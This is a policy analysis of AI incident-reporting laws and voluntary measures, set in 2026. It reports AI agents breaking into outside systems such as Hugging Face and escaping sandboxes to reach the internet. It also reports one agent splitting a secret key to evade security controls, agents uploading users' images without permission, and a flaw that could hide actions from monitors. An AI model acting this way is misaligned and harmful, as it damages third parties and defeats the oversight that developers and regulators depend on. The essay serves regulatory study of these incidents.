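Incident reporting is one of developers' few existing duties aimed at loss of control. California's law took effect in January 2026, six months before the Hugging Face break-in. The record since then can support opposite conclusions about such laws. They might seem useless, because agents escaped while one was in force, or unnecessary, because companies stopped training models without being legally required to.

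### What the laws require

| Instrument | What it requires on loss of control | From | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, including a model evading control; report certain incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Test the model, reduce its risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
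| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| White House Accord | Keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways; appoint an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | September 2026 | None, because it is voluntary |

Illinois has passed a law too, SB 315, which goes beyond disclosure by requiring safety audits from 2028.

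The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) leaves most of the detail to the companies. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. They must then follow the framework, but the law sets no minimum for what the framework must promise. A company may weaken a promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from an American advocacy group, criticizes all three state laws for not guaranteeing that a framework is adequate.

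The penalties are small for companies of this size. Even a developer at the revenue threshold takes in $1 million about every 17.5 hours. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. European fines can reach 3% of turnover, which is $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. The European Commission can also demand documents, test a model and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it, whereas California's attorney general has to sue even to collect a fine under SB 53.

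The same amendments removed risk assessments of internally used models from public view. Developers now send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal, so these summaries are probably the most relevant documents the law requires.

California's legislators wanted more transparency but did not claim that disclosure would be enough. They wrote in the law's preamble that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

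### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on September 29, 2026. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. Under the accord, an outside auditor has to assess whether a company's controls work as intended, which is a weaker test than whether they are good enough. For example, a monitoring program designed to read one transcript in fifty could pass the audit by doing so. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the document names no common auditor or single testing method.

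In December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They made a looser commitment on the board committees, which they "will aim" to have meet by the end of January.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) compares the Accord with the voluntary promises that similar companies made to President Biden in 2023. The law firm also sees a legal risk in one of the Accord's better ideas, regular meetings where the companies would set shared standards. Competitors that agree on how to run their businesses can break antitrust law, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

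Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton leads it with three other officials, including Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Force has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The FTC is investigating some of the companies that the Force has to work with.

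### Whether the state laws will last

The federal government has also tried to weaken state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge them. In July 2026, the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that neither the order nor the policy statement is a statute. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state law.

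Congress can override state laws on AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from June 2026, would have stopped states from adding duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 consists largely of risk transparency and incident reporting duties. In November, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, proposed that it override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues report that her new version would also widen incident reporting, but that her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes.

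The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The state laws give no official this power.

### The other incidents of 2026

Like OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's Claude models broke into other people's systems. Anthropic said on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, that the models had breached three organisations during misconfigured hacking tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case by the end of September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes a test incident at Meta.

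OpenAI found more cases when it reviewed its records after July. Its agents had interacted unexpectedly with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. ITWeb reports 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. Another agent, trying to access a different team's work, published a secret access key on the code-sharing site GitHub, splitting it into pieces to evade security controls. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

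Nobody knows how many such incidents occur. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database lists 30 since 2022, METR has documented 44, and OpenAI's image uploads alone exceed either total. The totals depend heavily on who was looking and what they counted.

### What the law does not make anyone report

SB 53 requires a report only for a "critical safety incident", of which there are four kinds:

- Somebody gains access to a frontier model's parameters, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
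- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

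The known incidents of 2026 do not appear to fit the first three, since no injuries or damage on that scale have come to light. The agent that split up the key comes closest to the fourth, but a leaked key to one team's work may not have raised the risk of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face agents got around several controls, but people could argue about whether they deceived OpenAI in doing so, and whether a hacking test is "designed to elicit" such behaviour. The developer judges these questions first, and it has reasons to prefer the narrow reading.

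A report might have come too late anyway. If OpenAI's discovery on July 5 that agents had taken over internal software had counted as a critical safety incident, SB 53's 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 20, a week after the attack ended. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have required a report by July 8, three days before the attack began. Even then, officials would have needed the power to halt the test, which SB 53 does not give them, and someone who understood the report.

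Other laws fill only some of these gaps. CNA says that a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it matters to investors, and that all 50 states require notice when certain personal data leak. But a developer may have no clear duty to tell the public about alarming behaviour in a test if nothing leaked and nobody suffered a loss. The EU also defines a serious incident mainly by harm, such as a death or serious damage to property. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a duty to report loss of control over agents promptly, and her framework does not mention injury as a condition.

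Outsiders cannot check whether companies report incidents as California requires. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous totals, starting in January 2027. It is unclear whether or when OpenAI reported the July break-in.

### The pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause on August 18, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and moved resources to safety work. By its own account, it kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Anthropic wrote on August 31 that it had halted outside hacking tests and suspended the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks.

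OpenAI stopped again after the September breach of its internet restrictions, which it traced to a configuration error, this time pausing training of its most capable models for 11 days. It resumed on October 1. During the pause, it had teams of its own agents attack the new barriers. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's findings. The agents discovered previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. OpenAI said they found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

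This is good evidence that OpenAI's containment improved, since the company fixed flaws that real agents had used. It is also worrying, because after two months of repairs the agents got through OpenAI's barriers by some of the same routes as in July. There is little outside confirmation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

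### The investigations

A senior FTC official confirmed at the end of September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. CNA's *California attorney general issues investigative subpoena to OpenAI* calls this the first official American enforcement action concerning rogue agents. The FTC enforces consumer protection law, so it can act against a company that makes false claims about its safeguards. It has weaker grounds to act against a company that has poor safeguards but never praised them.

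California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month. He said developers must ensure their models do not carry out cyberattacks "during model testing and development" as well as after release (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on November 17, accusing it of making deceptive claims about safety and developing models that could endanger the public (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

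Public nuisance law is much older than any AI law and covers interference with a right that everyone shares, such as safe use of a road. A court that finds a public nuisance can order the defendant to end it, which could affect OpenAI's conduct far more than a $1 million fine. A claim can also be based on the danger itself, not only on what the company said about it. It is uncertain whether a court will apply public nuisance law to a software developer's training methods.

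### What prompted each change

| Change | What came just before | What else may have contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers publish safety frameworks | Voluntary practice, before SB 53 made it compulsory | The expectation of a law |
| OpenAI pauses in August and rebuilds its barriers | The Hugging Face break-in | Fear of lawsuits and new laws |
| Anthropic suspends tests and some training | Its own models' break-ins, and OpenAI's | The same fears |
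| OpenAI pauses again in September | A model's escape to the internet | California's investigation, which opened that month |
| OpenAI notifies more than 100 organisations | Its review after the break-in | State laws on data breaches, and the investigations |
| OpenAI promises to admit embedded evaluators | The same promise from Anthropic | Public and political pressure |
| Six companies agree to hire outside auditors | Talks with the White House | The hope of avoiding binding rules |

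Most of the changes in how companies contain their systems came immediately after an incident. The timing is good evidence of what prompted each decision, but weaker evidence of why the company went as far as it did. A company has more reason to stop after an accident if it expects subpoenas. Axios has reported that the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so the investigation might have influenced even the August pause if OpenAI's managers knew about it.

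SB 53 deserves little credit for the existence of developers' safety frameworks, since the law's preamble states that the major developers already published them voluntarily. The law may have made the frameworks more durable, because a company that breaks its framework now risks a penalty. But nobody can observe which promises companies would have dropped without the law.

Competition probably best explains the promises to embed evaluators, since OpenAI made its promise only after Anthropic had. Here competition seems to have encouraged care, contrary to the usual worry that it makes every company less careful, though making a promise is easier than delaying a model.

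There is little direct evidence about customers. ITWeb cites a survey in which 49% of security decision-makers named AI agents as a concern. It also reports that Nvidia has launched a product that monitors agents from outside and stops them when they exceed their limits, presumably because Nvidia expects companies to want it. None of the developers has said it paused training because customers asked.

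In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. ARI claims that his administration now regularly prevents releases, using criteria the administration has not specified. If so, some developers that seemed to delay models voluntarily may have been responding to private requests from officials. Such requests would not appear in any statute and might not appear in any public record.

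### Why the record cannot settle the argument

The effect of SB 53 is hard to measure because nobody can observe how the same developers would have acted in 2026 without the law. Comparing 2026 with 2025 does not separate the effect of the law from the effect of changes in the models, which became much better at hacking over the same period. Comparing covered companies with exempt ones does not help much either, because the law covers all the largest American developers and the exempt ones are mostly too small to train similar systems. The steamboat researchers at least had dozens of explosions before and after each Act, and an earlier trend to compare them with.

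Counting disclosed incidents can make a successful law look like a failure. Suppose developers have 50 serious incidents in the year before a reporting law and disclose 20% of them, so the public hears of 10. The next year, the law makes developers more careful and incidents fall to 20, but they now disclose 80% of them, so the public hears of 16. Known incidents have risen by 60% even though the actual number has fallen by 60%.

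An incident under a disclosure law is also weak evidence about other kinds of law. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disconnect its tests from the internet or to stop them when an alert came in. A published framework and a small fine did not prevent the break-in. A duty to halt the test might have failed too, but in July 2026 no American law imposed one.

The voluntary pauses are equally weak evidence that companies need no law. A company decides how long to stop by weighing its own costs. Suppose a full repair takes 60 days and each day of pause costs the developer $50 million, or $3 billion in all. If another escape would cost the developer an expected $1 billion and other people an expected $5 billion, the developer will not wait for the full repair, although the public would want it to. Both pauses at OpenAI ended when the company decided it was ready, and nobody outside the company has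 shown whether 11 days was long enough.

This record also includes only the pauses that companies announced. It would not show a case where a developer found agents outside their limits and carried on. OpenAI's decision of June 27 would also be missing if the agents had not attacked another company two weeks later.

California's lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over the messages in which its managers decided when to stop and resume training. Unlike a comparison of dates, those messages might show whether anyone mentioned SB 53, a regulator, a customer or Anthropic.
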